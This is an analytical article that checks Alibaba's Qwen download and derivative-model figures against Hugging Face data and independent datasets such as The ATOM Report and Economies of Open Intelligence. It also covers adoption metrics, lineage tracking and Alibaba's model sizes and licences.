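The number of released models is weak evidence for the opposite. 羊城派 found about 458 models on the Qwen team's Hugging Face page, close to Alibaba's "more than 460", so Alibaba may have used Hugging Face data for the announcement. But the same announcement claims about twice as many derivative models as Hugging Face found, so at least one of its numbers comes from another source or uses a different definition. The evidence that 3 billion is an all-time total is fairly strong, but it is unclear whether that total includes ModelScope.

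Alibaba could settle both questions by publishing a short table of each platform's downloads, the start and end dates, the accounts included and the rule for counting a download. The rule matters because the Hub and ModelScope may count the same behaviour differently, which would leave their sum without a clear meaning.

Anyone who saved the Hub's all-time download counts for Qwen's roughly 458 repositories in mid-August could add them up to check the Hub's share of Alibaba's figure. If the sum were close to 3 billion, the Hub could account for the entire figure, but a sum near 2.7 billion would mean that Alibaba had included other sites. Comparing the August counts with ones saved in mid-February would also show how many of the Hub downloads came in the six months between.

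### Articles that credited Hugging Face

Bloomberg's article gave Alibaba's figure of 3 billion alongside Hugging Face's totals for Google and Meta, but left out Hugging Face's total for Qwen. A reader could easily assume that all three figures came from Hugging Face, and several writers seem to have done so.

Zhang's article in the Global Times is one example. According to it-daily's *Dominance in open-source AI*, Hugging Face analyses showed that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads within six months. Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally* likewise says Qwen overtook Meta and Google "on Hugging Face" with 3 billion downloads over six months.

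The mistake makes a company's claim look like a platform's measurement and exaggerates Qwen's lead. Dividing 3 billion by Hugging Face's figures for Google and Meta gives Qwen 7.2 times as many downloads as Google and 13.2 times as many as Meta, instead of 4.9 and 9 times.

If Alibaba's 3 billion is an all-time total, the larger ratios compare about three years of Qwen downloads with seven months of Google's and Meta's. An all-time comparison would also have to include Llama's downloads from 2023 and 2024, when Meta was still ahead.

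## When Qwen passed Meta, according to independent datasets

Qwen overtook Meta's Llama in cumulative downloads by October 2025, well before Alibaba announced its 3 billion downloads. Chinese open-weight models had overtaken American ones that summer. Coverage in August 2026, for example in Fortune (2026), presented Qwen as having only just passed its Chinese rivals and Meta "to become the world's No. 1 artificial-intelligence model".

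The earlier dates come mostly from researchers who built their own datasets from the Hub's records. Qwen is ahead of Meta in all of these datasets, but the size of its lead varies widely. In the one that removes repeat downloads, DeepSeek is ahead of both.

### The ATOM Report's 1,500 models

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, and Florian Brand published *The ATOM Report* in April 2026 and revised it in May. Lambert campaigns for more American open models, so he has some reason to stress the Chinese lead, but the report's download counts come from Hugging Face.

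Lambert and Brand hand-picked about 1,500 language models to cover the main releases since ChatGPT from developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta. They left out embedding models, such as all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and copies in GGUF and similar formats.

This selection is the main step in cleaning the data, and it removes whole categories of model but not repeat downloads. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, uses an earlier version of the dataset with 1,152 models. It calls downloads "a very noisy metric" but the best one available.

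By 27 March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million cumulative downloads in this dataset, about twice Meta's 476.0 million. Qwen accounted for about four-fifths of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, and Meta for about two-thirds of the 723 million downloads of American models.

Qwen had 153.6 million downloads in February 2026, more than DeepSeek, the second-largest Chinese developer, had reached in total by January (128.2 million).

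Most of Qwen's downloads were of small models. Lambert and Brand also list the ten most-downloaded models in each of seven size classes, as of 23 May 2026. Qwen has 27 of the 70 places and Meta has 16. The 27 Qwen models had about 1.3 billion downloads in total, and 88% of those were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The most downloaded of all was Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct, a 2-billion-parameter model that can read both images and text, with 206.8 million.

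Above 250 billion parameters the order changes. DeepSeek has 47% of the downloads in that class, and Qwen's best model there is only tenth.

### Comparing models of different sizes

A model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. Raw counts therefore say little about whether a large model has done well. Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) to compare each model with others of similar size and age:

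RAM = the model's downloads since release ÷ the downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class at the same age

They calculate the second number, the cutoff, from 20 popular models in each size class. They take the tenth-highest download count at 7, 14, 30, 60, 90, 180 and 365 days after release. A score above 1 means a model has more downloads than the tenth-ranked model had at the same age. An average would be a worse cutoff because one extremely popular model among the smallest can raise it to about ten times the median.

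Qwen3.5-4B, for example, which Alibaba released in February 2026, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The cutoff for models with 1 to 5 billion parameters was 500,000 at that age, so its score was 2.4 million divided by 500,000, or 4.8. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the largest open model of the same generation, had slightly fewer downloads, 2.2 million, but it scored 10.1 because the cutoff in its size class was only about 220,000.

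| Model | Developer | Size class (parameters) | Downloads after 30 days | Approximate cutoff | RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Alibaba | 1–5 billion | 2.4 million | 500,000 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Alibaba | 10–50 billion | 5.0 million | 620,000 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Alibaba | 100–250 billion | 1.5 million | 210,000 | 7.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | OpenAI | 100–250 billion | 2.7 million | 210,000 | 13.1 |
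| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | Over 250 billion | 2.2 million | 220,000 | 10.1 |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai | Over 250 billion | 4.4 million | 220,000 | 20.2 |

All four Qwen models far exceeded their cutoffs, which suggests that Qwen's success isn't limited to tiny models that software loads by default. But OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did even better in their classes.

Early popularity doesn't always last. MiniMax M2.1, another Chinese model, fell from 4.16 after 7 days to 0.78 after 90. GPT-OSS 120B was still at 20.3 after 180 days, and Lambert and Brand expect it to become one of the most-downloaded models ever.

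Lambert and Brand also update the cutoffs every quarter, so scores from different quarters aren't directly comparable. GLM-5 scored 5.93 with 362,000 downloads in its first week. Its successor, GLM-5.3, had about 410,000 downloads one week after its September 2026 release but scored only 3.39 on Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a public index of notable models. If the two models belong to the same size class, the cutoff roughly doubled.

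RAM still can't distinguish downloads by people from downloads by automated pipelines. It helps only insofar as automated tests inflate the counts of similar models to a similar degree.

### What happens when repeat downloads are removed

*Economies of Open Intelligence*, by Longpre and colleagues, used better data for this problem: weekly counts from June 2020 to August 2025 in which Hugging Face counted at most one download of each model per user per day. The software company's test pipeline from the earlier example would add one download a day instead of 600, if Hugging Face recognised its machines as a single user.

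Next, the researchers dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. The remaining 851,000 of the Hub's 1.88 million models accounted for 97.6% of all downloads.

The third filter in their main analysis counts only downloads of models that were less than a year old at the time. Old models often keep getting downloaded because nobody has updated the software that loads them. The researchers give the example of OPT-125M, a small Meta model that vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, downloaded automatically in its own tests. Almost nobody used it for anything else. Without this filter, BERT and other old models made up much more of the total.

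Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers 15.8%, the first time China had led. Over the whole period since 2020, the United States had 27.5% and China 6.3%.

China's one-year lead is only 1.3 percentage points, and it depends on the researchers' decision to assign each model to the country where the organisation that uploaded it has its headquarters. Individuals with no stated affiliation had 33.8% of the year's downloads, and international or online groups had 23.8%. One repackaging account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4%, about as much as either country. Many of the models such accounts upload are converted copies of other developers' work, so crediting the copies to their original developers could widen China's lead or reverse it.

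DeepSeek had 9.6% of the year's downloads and Qwen had 4.6%. *The ATOM Report* has them in the opposite order, with Qwen's cumulative total about seven times DeepSeek's. The periods differ, and Qwen grew quickly after August 2025, but that can't easily account for so large a reversal. More likely, many people downloaded DeepSeek's R1 once to try it in early 2025, while software kept downloading the same small Qwen models. Daily deduplication reduces the count of repeated downloads far more than that of one-time downloads.

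The ranking overstates DeepSeek's position in one respect, because some of its popular models are Qwen models that it trained further on R1's output, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

Qwen still leads Meta on this measure. No Meta account is among the year's ten largest, the smallest of which had a 2.2% share. Even if Meta's two main accounts had each just missed the list, their combined share would have been slightly below Qwen's. The cut-off date hurt Meta, though, because it excluded the very popular Llama 3.1, which Meta had released a few weeks earlier, in July 2024.

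Counting repeat downloads greatly increases the totals. In AI World's counts, which include repeats, Chinese models made up more than 45% of downloads of recently uploaded models in 2025, and the smaller Qwen2.5 models alone had more than 750 million downloads. In the deduplicated data, Qwen's 4.6% share would be only about 100 million downloads even if all 2.2 billion downloads recorded since 2020 had occurred in that year.

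This weakens the case that repeat downloads inflate every family's count equally, at least for Qwen and DeepSeek. It casts less doubt on Qwen's lead over Meta, because Meta's small Llama models are also well suited to automated testing.

American companies had lost most of their early dominance before Qwen passed Meta. Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of cumulative downloads. Then the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, led thousands of hobbyists to publish their own adaptations, and downloads spread across many small developers. In 2025, downloads began to concentrate again, this time around Chinese developers.

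### Hugging Face's figure of 41%

In its Spring 2026 report, published on 17 March, Hugging Face said Chinese models had passed American ones in monthly and overall downloads. Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, a summary of the report, gives the period as February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share as 36.5%.

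Hugging Face explains little about how it calculated these shares. Together they leave 22.5% for everyone else, yet the same report attributes about half of all downloads over the past four years to individuals and groups with no clear home country. Hugging Face may have credited copies to the original developers, or left out models that it couldn't assign to a country. Either choice would mean that the 41% can't be compared with the 17.1% in *Economies of Open Intelligence*.

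The ratios are easier to compare:

| Source | Period | Models covered | Chinese downloads for every 100 American |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Economies of Open Intelligence* | August 2024 to August 2025 | All types, created within the year | 108 |
| Hugging Face, spring report | February 2025 to February 2026 | All types | 112 |
| *The ATOM Report* | Cumulative to March 2026 | About 1,500 language models | 159 |

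*The ATOM Report* shows a much larger lead for China than the other two sources do, probably because it counts only language models. The other two also cover image, speech and embedding models, where older American releases such as OpenAI's CLIP and Whisper remain popular. China leads in open AI models in all three datasets, but its lead is large only among language models.

### The date of the overtaking

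A model family can pass an older one in monthly downloads long before it does in total downloads. Llama had been popular since 2023, so Qwen needed a period of higher monthly downloads to catch up in total.

The Stochastic Parrot reports that Qwen's share of monthly language-model downloads rose from 7% in July 2024 to 29% in September 2025, when Meta's models had 50.7 million downloads. That works out to about 16% of the total, or a little over half of Qwen's share. Qwen must therefore have passed Meta in monthly downloads during those fourteen months.

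| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Qwen has 7% of monthly language-model downloads |
| Summer 2025 | Chinese models pass American ones |
| September 2025 | Qwen has 29% of monthly language-model downloads, Meta about 16% |
| By October 2025 | Qwen passes Llama in cumulative downloads |
| December 2025 | Qwen has more monthly downloads than all other tracked developers combined |
| March 2026 | Qwen has twice Meta's cumulative downloads |
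| August 2026 | Alibaba announces more than 3 billion downloads |

Xinhua reported that Qwen passed Meta in October, and according to *The ATOM Report*, Chinese models as a whole passed American ones in the summer. State media have an interest in such a story, but the American researchers' numbers fit it well. Qwen was gaining on Llama in September and had twice Meta's total by March, so it probably passed Meta in the autumn.

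The December figure comes from the newsletter Interconnects. That month, five small Qwen3 models had more downloads than all the models it tracked from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax combined.

Researchers had also reported that Qwen passed Meta well before Alibaba's announcement, so the news in August 2026 was the size of Qwen's lead. *Economies of Open Intelligence* appeared in December 2025, and Hugging Face's spring report came out five months before the company's summer totals for Qwen, Google and Meta.

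### Why these totals are lower than Hugging Face's

Hugging Face's figure of 2.045 billion Qwen downloads for January to July 2026 averages 9.6 million a day. Lambert and Brand found 153.6 million for February, or 5.5 million a day, which is about 57% of Hugging Face's daily average.

Growth could explain part of the gap, since February came early in the period. But the cumulative totals suggest that the choice of models matters more. If Qwen had started from Alibaba's January figure of 1 billion and grown at Hugging Face's average pace, it would have had about 1.6 billion downloads on the Hub by 27 March. Lambert and Brand counted 942.1 million by that date, or 58% of the estimate. If the estimate starts from the lower January figure of 700 million, their count is 67% of it.

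So their selection seems to cover roughly three-fifths of Qwen's downloads on the Hub. The rest would include downloads of Qwen's embedding models and of many specialised or minor releases among Alibaba's 460.

Quantised copies explain less of the difference than one might expect, because Hugging Face's total also seems to exclude nearly all GGUF files. Copies uploaded by other accounts matter more in comparisons with AI World, which presumably counted them. AI World credited Llama 3.1 and 3.2 with more than 500 million downloads in 2025, which is more than Meta's cumulative total in *The ATOM Report*.

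Which total to use depends on the purpose. Lambert and Brand's count is the closest measure of the popularity of Alibaba's main language models. A count of the Hub's traffic should include every repository. The deduplicated data are the best starting point for estimating how many people have downloaded Qwen, although they end in August 2025.

### Meta's share and the American recovery

Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, has since turned its data into a public website, the *Open Models Dashboard*, which updates download and derivative counts daily and compares the United States, China and the European Union. According to Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*, the dashboard is meant to show the gap between the United States and China and which developers are growing. The daily counts should make it easier to date the next overtaking.

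The Stochastic Parrot put Qwen's share of language-model downloads for September 2026 at 51% and Meta's at 4.6%, down from a high of about 30%. Meta's share fell mostly because other developers' downloads grew. Its monthly downloads fell 19% in a year, from 50.7 million to 40.8 million, while the total for all developers rose 2.8-fold. If Meta's downloads had held steady, its share would still have fallen below 6%.

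At the start of 2026, Interconnects described Llama as still by far the most downloaded Western model family, even though Meta was no longer updating or supporting it.

OpenAI came closest. By the end of 2025, its two GPT-OSS models had about as many monthly downloads as all of DeepSeek's models or all of Mistral's. In Lambert and Brand's data, OpenAI had 79.0 million downloads between July 2025 and spring 2026, and DeepSeek had 118.0 million. Three smaller American developers, Nvidia, the Allen Institute for AI and IBM, had a combined 54 million from August 2025 to late March 2026.

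More American models followed in the autumn of 2026. 凤凰网, citing Hugging Face's autumn review, reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had reached 2.44 million downloads and Meta's Muse-Glimmer-30B 1.25 million. Meta released Muse-Glimmer under an Apache licence, without the custom terms it had attached to Llama. Inkling-2-Mini, from the American company Thinking Machines, received 6,921 likes in 13 days, the fastest rise for any Western model on the Hub.

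These are good results for new models, but at its average pace from January to July, Qwen would get 2.44 million downloads in about six hours. American models compare better with Qwen on RAM. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B was at 11.0 after 60 days, ahead of Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at 6.7.

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicted that the United States would slowly regain ground in adoption from early 2027, citing Google's Gemma 4, Nemotron and the models of the start-up Arcee AI as signs of it. He expects this to take time because China's growth has to slow before it can reverse. If he is right, the change will appear first in monthly shares and RAM scores, and later in cumulative totals, where Qwen now has a head start like the one that once kept Llama in front.

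## How many models have been built on Qwen

Alibaba says other developers have made more than 300,000 models from Qwen. Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its Hub at almost the same time. Making and uploading a model takes more effort than downloading one, so these counts could be better evidence than download counts of what developers choose to work with. But they depend heavily on what counts as a model built on Qwen.

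### How the Hub records a model's parent

Hugging Face relies mostly on uploaders to declare where their models came from. Each repository has a model card, a page that describes the model, with a block of structured data at the top. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model Cards* explains that uploaders can name the parent model there in a field called base_model. The field covers fine-tunes, quantised versions, adapters and merges. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that users load with the parent model to change how it behaves. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, and its uploader names all of them as parents.

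The Hub infers the type of relation unless the uploader sets it, and the results are somewhat messy. The metadata behind *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), which runs to March 2025, contains eleven values for the relation, not just these four.

Some uploaders leave the base_model field blank. A Hugging Face staff member, julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, once asked bartowski, who converts other people's models to GGUF, to fill it in. Bartowski liked the result and promised to include the field from then on. Any earlier conversion with a blank field would not have appeared among its parent model's derivatives.

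Software now does some of this work, because many programs that upload models also write the structured data. These programs are less likely than hobbyists to leave out a field. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of family trees among 1.86 million Hub models, found that model cards become shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

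Public counts also exclude derivatives kept in private repositories. Thinking Machines offers a tool that uploads developers' fine-tuned models to the Hub, and its instructions use Qwen3.5-4B as the example base model. The tool makes each new repository private unless the developer changes a setting.

### Two generations from Qwen2.5-32B

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, and bartowski then converted DeepSeek's model to GGUF. The GGUF version is two steps removed from Alibaba's original, and whether it counts as a Qwen derivative depends on the counting method.

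A count of direct children includes DeepSeek's model in Qwen's total and bartowski's conversion of that model in DeepSeek's. Tracing each chain back to its start includes both in Qwen's total, but only if every uploader along the way named a parent. If DeepSeek left the parent field blank, the chain would end at DeepSeek, and Qwen's total would omit DeepSeek's model and everything made from it.

One can also search by tags, the short labels on a model's page, some chosen by the uploader and others generated automatically. Those on Alibaba's QwQ-32B include "qwen2", the name of its architecture. DeepSeek's model has the same architecture, so a search for that tag could find it even with a blank field. The search would also find models trained from scratch using Qwen's published design. These contain none of Alibaba's parameters, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* would not count them. Its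 instructions for labelling data required a derived model to inherit another model's weights, not just share its architecture or code.

Hugging Face's summer total seems to include only models built directly on Qwen's own. In the ranking that Constellation Research quotes, Unsloth comes third, although it mostly repackages other developers' models. If Hugging Face had traced every model back to its original base model, it would have credited nearly all of Unsloth's derivatives to Qwen, Google, Meta and others. A fine-tune of Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model therefore probably counts toward Unsloth's total, not Qwen's.

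Researchers are developing ways to trace a model's ancestry from its weights, which would make the metadata field unnecessary. *Witness Overlap* (2026) compares a pair of related models with other members of their family to work out which came first. In a test on three families of language models, all rounded to 8 bits, it identified every root and the direction of all 37 parent-child links. It usually placed a merged model below its parents' shared ancestor, but could not identify the parents.

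Applying such a method to the whole Hub would be a huge job because it would mean downloading and comparing the weights. *Spanner* (2026), which proposes another measure of this kind, reports that the Hub had 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026.

### Six counts of Qwen's derivatives

| Date | Counted by | Models built on Qwen | Stated scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Alibaba | 180,000 | Hugging Face |
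| March 2026 | Hugging Face | Over 113,000 | Derivatives on the Hub |
| March 2026 | Hugging Face | Over 200,000 | The same, plus all models that tag Qwen |
| August 2026 | Hugging Face | 151,448 | Derivatives on the Hub |
| August 2026 | Alibaba | Over 300,000 | Not specified |
| November 2026 | Hugging Face | Over 170,000 | Derivatives on the Hub |

Hugging Face's three narrower counts are fairly consistent. Its summer report says that 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day from January to July. At 195 a day, the middle of that range, the total would have been about 110,000 at the start of the year and would have passed the March report's figure of 113,000 in mid-January, so that report presumably used data that were already two months old. If the same pace continued after July, the total would have reached about 175,000 by 30 November, when Hugging Face published its autumn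 report. 凤凰网 gives that report's figure as more than 170,000.

On this count, Hugging Face would not reach 300,000 until about the autumn of 2028. Alibaba can't simply have used more recent data.

ModelScope accounts for only part of the gap. Alibaba's October 2025 figure of 180,000 was for Hugging Face, but Hugging Face itself reported only 113,000 five months later. Alibaba must have been using a broader definition.

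Tags are the best candidate. In its spring report, Hugging Face said that including every model that tags Qwen raised the total from more than 113,000 to more than 200,000, or by about 77%. If the same proportion holds at other dates, one can estimate what a count with tags would have found:

| Date | Narrow count | With tags, estimated | Alibaba's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | About 98,000 (extrapolated) | 173,000 | 180,000 |
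| August 2026 | 151,448 | 268,000 | Over 300,000 |

The October estimate is within 4% of Alibaba's figure, but it assumes that derivatives appeared at the same daily rate in late 2025 as in 2026, so the match could be partly luck. For August, tags would account for nearly four-fifths of the gap and leave about 32,000 models unexplained, some of which could be on ModelScope. The spring total may also have been well above the 200,000 that Hugging Face gave as a minimum, and a total of 224,000 would close the gap.

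Another possibility is that Alibaba also counts indirect derivatives, such as models built on Unsloth's versions of Qwen. If Hugging Face ranked Unsloth and Meta in the same way, Unsloth's total is between Meta's roughly 58,000 and Google's 82,506. Even if all of Unsloth's derivatives came from Qwen, adding them to the 151,448 would give at most 234,000. The rest would have to come from Qwen indirectly through thousands of other accounts. Many indirect derivatives also have Qwen tags, so this explanation overlaps with the first and the two can't be added together.

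According to Fortune, Alibaba said in an emailed statement that Qwen's "ecosystem has spawned" the derivatives, which could fit either counting method. Zhang attributed the figure to the Qwen team and described the models as built on top of Alibaba's. Neither account gives a rule for counting.

Hugging Face's figure of 151,448 probably undercounts the public models that contain Qwen's weights, because it depends on the base_model field and seems to leave out later generations. Alibaba's figure of 300,000 could be too high if it includes models that share only Qwen's design. Hugging Face's figure is better for comparing Qwen with other companies' models, because Hugging Face applied the same method to all of them.

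### Qwen's lead over Google and Meta

Hugging Face found 2.6 times as many derivatives of Qwen as of all Meta's models, and 4.7 times as many as of Llama alone. That works out to about 58,000 derivatives for Meta, including 32,000 for Llama. Qwen also has about 11,000 more derivatives than Google and Meta combined.

These leads are much smaller than the ones in downloads:

| | Qwen's derivatives as a multiple, all time | Qwen's downloads as a multiple, January to July 2026 |
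|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Meta | 2.6 | 9.0 |

Repeat downloads may explain some of the difference, since an automated test that loads a model 600 times a day creates no derivatives. The periods also matter, because the derivative counts include all the years when Llama was more popular than Qwen, while the download counts cover only seven months of 2026.

New derivatives give a fairer comparison with recent downloads. For *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand counted only derivatives that named one of their roughly 1,500 language models as a parent and had more than five downloads. They excluded GGUF files and copies in MLX, a similar format for Apple computers. By this stricter count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% in August 2024 to 11%. Qwen was then gaining about six times as many derivatives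 as Meta, which is closer to its lead in downloads.

The 69% may be slightly inflated because Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month. From May 2025 onward, Qwen's share was usually 40% or more and growing slowly.

Lambert and Brand say Qwen first became the most popular base model in June 2024, but that most of that month's spike came from spam that their filter missed. Meta then led for the rest of the year. Qwen's lasting rise began with Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024.

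Hugging Face's count of models built on Llama is probably too low. Developers can avoid Meta's access form by starting from a copy on another account, such as Unsloth's, and they may then list that copy as the parent instead of Meta's original. This also happens with Qwen, but developers have less reason to avoid Alibaba's own repositories.

Google's total of 82,506 derivatives is more than twice Llama's, which is surprising because Lambert and Brand found that Llama and Gemma each accounted for about 10% of new derivatives over the past year. Hugging Face's figure for Google probably includes many derivatives of older models that do other jobs, such as classifying images.

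### Fine-tunes, conversions and unused uploads

If the 151,448 derivatives include all 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, the conversions make up 19% of the total. The AI Wire reported that outsiders published all but 54 of the conversions; outsiders therefore do almost all the work of getting Qwen onto personal computers. The other 123,000 or so derivatives must be fine-tunes, adapters, merges and copies quantised in other formats, in unknown proportions.

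Conversions could be a much larger share of recent uploads. Across all developers' models, the number of repositories labelled GGUF grew by 464% in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 16% for Transformers, the usual format for fine-tuning. If Qwen's conversions grew as fast, about 23,500 appeared in that period, or roughly 110 a day, which would be more than half of all new Qwen derivatives. But growth that fast may partly come from uploaders or Hugging Face labelling older repositories.

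The Decoder describes a Stanford analysis in which monthly uploads of fine-tuned models peaked at nearly 6,000 in April 2025. Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models were the main bases that year. In 2026, Qwen alone was gaining 5,400 to 6,300 derivatives of all types a month. Unless fine-tuning grew a lot in between, these figures also imply that many Qwen derivatives are not fine-tunes.

A fine-tune is evidence that someone had a use for Qwen, even if only as an experiment, while a conversion may show only that someone runs a script on every new release. Conversions are still useful to the people who download them, and some are more popular than the originals. But because it includes conversions, 151,448 is too high as a measure of how many developers have built something new.

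Many Qwen derivatives also have almost no users. By the summer, 85.6% of models on the Hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. If the same share holds for Qwen derivatives, only about 22,000 of them have been downloaded at least 200 times.

In the spring report, about half of models had fewer than 200 downloads. At that rate, about 76,000 Qwen derivatives would have at least 200. The two reports can't both be right if they used the same definition. The Hub had 2 million models in the spring, so half would be 1 million with at least 200 downloads, but the summer figures imply only about 430,000, and lifetime downloads shouldn't fall. Under either report, at least half of Qwen's derivatives have probably been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total.

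Successful versions made by other people can account for much of a developer's downloads. By The Stochastic Parrot's count for September 2026, versions on other accounts received 70% of downloads for the French developer Mistral, 38% for Qwen and 8% for OpenAI. OpenAI's models evidently became popular with little help from such versions.

### Do derivatives attract more users?

Analysts often argue that Qwen's derivatives will protect its lead. theCUBE Research, a technology research firm, calls this "ecosystem gravity". Developers who use Qwen make versions for particular industries, languages and devices. Newcomers then choose Qwen too because they can find a version that nearly fits their needs, along with software and advice for adapting it. Some of them publish their own versions, and the process repeats.

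CCPIT adds that a popular model can end up in thousands of products its developer doesn't operate. eWeek considers the models built on Qwen more important than the download count because they could give Alibaba influence over specialised systems.

Without GGUF conversions, far fewer people could run Qwen on a laptop. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* describes developers reusing Qwen as a component in many settings, with no single version responsible for its influence. Developers also release new derivatives steadily, which suggests that Qwen doesn't depend on the excitement around each launch.

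The same steadiness casts doubt on the stronger claim that derivatives lead to more derivatives. If they did, the number of new ones per day should rise as the total grows. Qwen's total grew by almost 40% from January to July, but the daily number stayed between 180 and 210. The autumn figure shows no acceleration either. The effect may be real but offset by stronger competition, or it may help Qwen keep its share without increasing it.

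The same causes could also explain both Qwen's downloads and its derivatives. Hugging Face attributes Qwen's popularity to regular releases, a wide range of sizes and Apache licences. A developer attracted by these would download Qwen and perhaps fine-tune it, whether or not 150,000 other people had done so.

The rapid decline of Qwen's rivals is the best evidence against a lasting lock-in. European models, mostly Mistral's, were the base for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and only 4% two years later. Meta lost most of its share in eighteen months. These declines suggest that a large stock of derivatives doesn't keep developers loyal by itself.

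Llama and Gemma each kept about 10% despite few new releases, so existing derivatives, tools and habits seem to slow a decline. Interconnects wrote at the start of 2026 that overtaking Qwen that year looked "impossible overall". That was a reasonable forecast for one year, but over two or three years Qwen's position probably depends more on whether Alibaba keeps releasing good open models than on how many derivatives it already has.

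### American models adapted from Chinese ones

According to 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face found that most open models above 100 billion parameters released by American organisations from January to July 2026 were versions of Chinese models. The organisations had fine-tuned or quantised the Chinese models, converted their format, or adapted them to particular hardware.

The chipmaker AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models in the seven-month period but released no original base model of that size. AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 new repositories in that time, more than any other American organisation. Hugging Face says many of these are optimised for the companies' own chips and help to show what the hardware can do.

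Nvidia has also trained large models of its own. Its Nemotron 3 series, Thinking Machines' Inkling and Arcee AI's Trinity-Large are the main American models above 100 billion parameters that were not built on another model. Inkling has 952 billion parameters and Nemotron 3 Ultra has 561 billion.

华尔街见闻's headline describes American open models as copying China's homework. That is a bit unfair to a company like AMD, which has good reason to make popular models run well on its chips and doesn't present the conversions as inventions. Repackaging a model is much cheaper than training one, so most releases can be adaptations even when several American companies can train originals. The finding is better evidence that customers want to run large Chinese models on American hardware.

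It also concerns Chinese models in general. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax focus on very large models, so many of the American versions are probably based on their models rather than Alibaba's. Even if every new AMD and Nvidia repository were a version of Qwen, they would make up only about 0.3% of Qwen's derivatives.

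## What Alibaba released, in which sizes and under which licences

Alibaba itself has released a little over 460 Qwen models, most of which are versions of a smaller number of trained models. They range from under 1 billion to 2.4 trillion parameters, and companies can use most of the recent ones commercially with few conditions. But in 2026, Alibaba kept the main models of one generation closed and put a new restriction on the largest model it released.

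### What the 460 models are

The total covers both Hugging Face and ModelScope, according to eWeek's August 2026 article on the Qwen3.8 licences. Alibaba presumably counts a model only once if it is on both sites, since the Qwen team's Hugging Face page alone had about 458 models.

On the Hub, Qwen groups its models into collections, which are lists of related repositories. There were 35 shortly before the August releases, and their names give a rough idea of what the models do:

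| Type | Collections | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| General language models | 10 | Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.6 |
| Code and mathematics | 5 | Qwen3-Coder, Qwen2.5-Math |
| Speech, audio and mixed input | 5 | Qwen3-ASR, Qwen3-TTS, Qwen3-Omni |
| Reading images and video | 4 | Qwen3-VL |
| Search (embedding and ranking) | 4 | Qwen3-Embedding |
| Generating images | 1 | Qwen-Image |
| Other | 6 | Qwen3Guard, which screens text for harmful content |

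Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 accept images as well as text, and the Qwen team reports that Qwen3.5 outperforms the separate Qwen3-VL models on visual tasks.

Within the general language models, Alibaba used to release a full range of sizes in each generation. Since April 2026 it has released no more than two sizes per generation:

| Generation | Open-weight sizes in the main series |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 (2024) | 5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters |
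| Qwen2.5 (2024) | 7, from 0.5 to 72 billion |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 8, from 0.6 to 235 billion |
| Qwen3.5 (February and March 2026) | 8, from 0.8 to 397 billion |
| Qwen3.6 (April 2026) | 2, of 27 and 35 billion |
| Qwen3.7 (mid-2026) | None |
| Qwen3.8 (August 2026) | 2, of 27 billion and 2.4 trillion |
| Qwen4 (December 2026) | 1 so far, of 35 billion |

### How one launch becomes dozens of repositories

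When Alibaba launched Qwen2.5 in September 2024, it announced more than 100 models. The main series had only seven sizes, but Alibaba published each in several versions:

1. It trained a base model in each size, which continues whatever text it receives. That makes 7 repositories.
2. It trained each base model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which makes 14.
3. It quantised each of the seven instruction-following models in four ways: as GGUF, with a method called AWQ, and with another called GPTQ at both 8 and 4 bits. That adds 28 and makes 42.

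Hugging Face listed 46 items in this collection in March 2025. Collections can also contain demos and papers, which may account for the other four. In late 2024 it listed 40 items for Qwen2.5-Coder, which had its own collection, and 39 for the older Qwen2. If nearly all of these items are models, these three collections from a single year make up more than a quarter of Alibaba's 460 models.

In 2025 Alibaba also began publishing separate versions for different styles of answering. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, listed six Qwen models, in three sizes, released between 21 and 31 July. At both 235 and 30 billion parameters, Alibaba released a "Thinking" model, which reasons at length before it answers, and an "Instruct" model, which answers directly.

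More recent launches have produced fewer repositories. Qwen3.6, for example, consists of two models and two 8-bit copies. Users of Qwen3.8-27B can turn reasoning off for a single request, so they don't need a second model for answers without reasoning.

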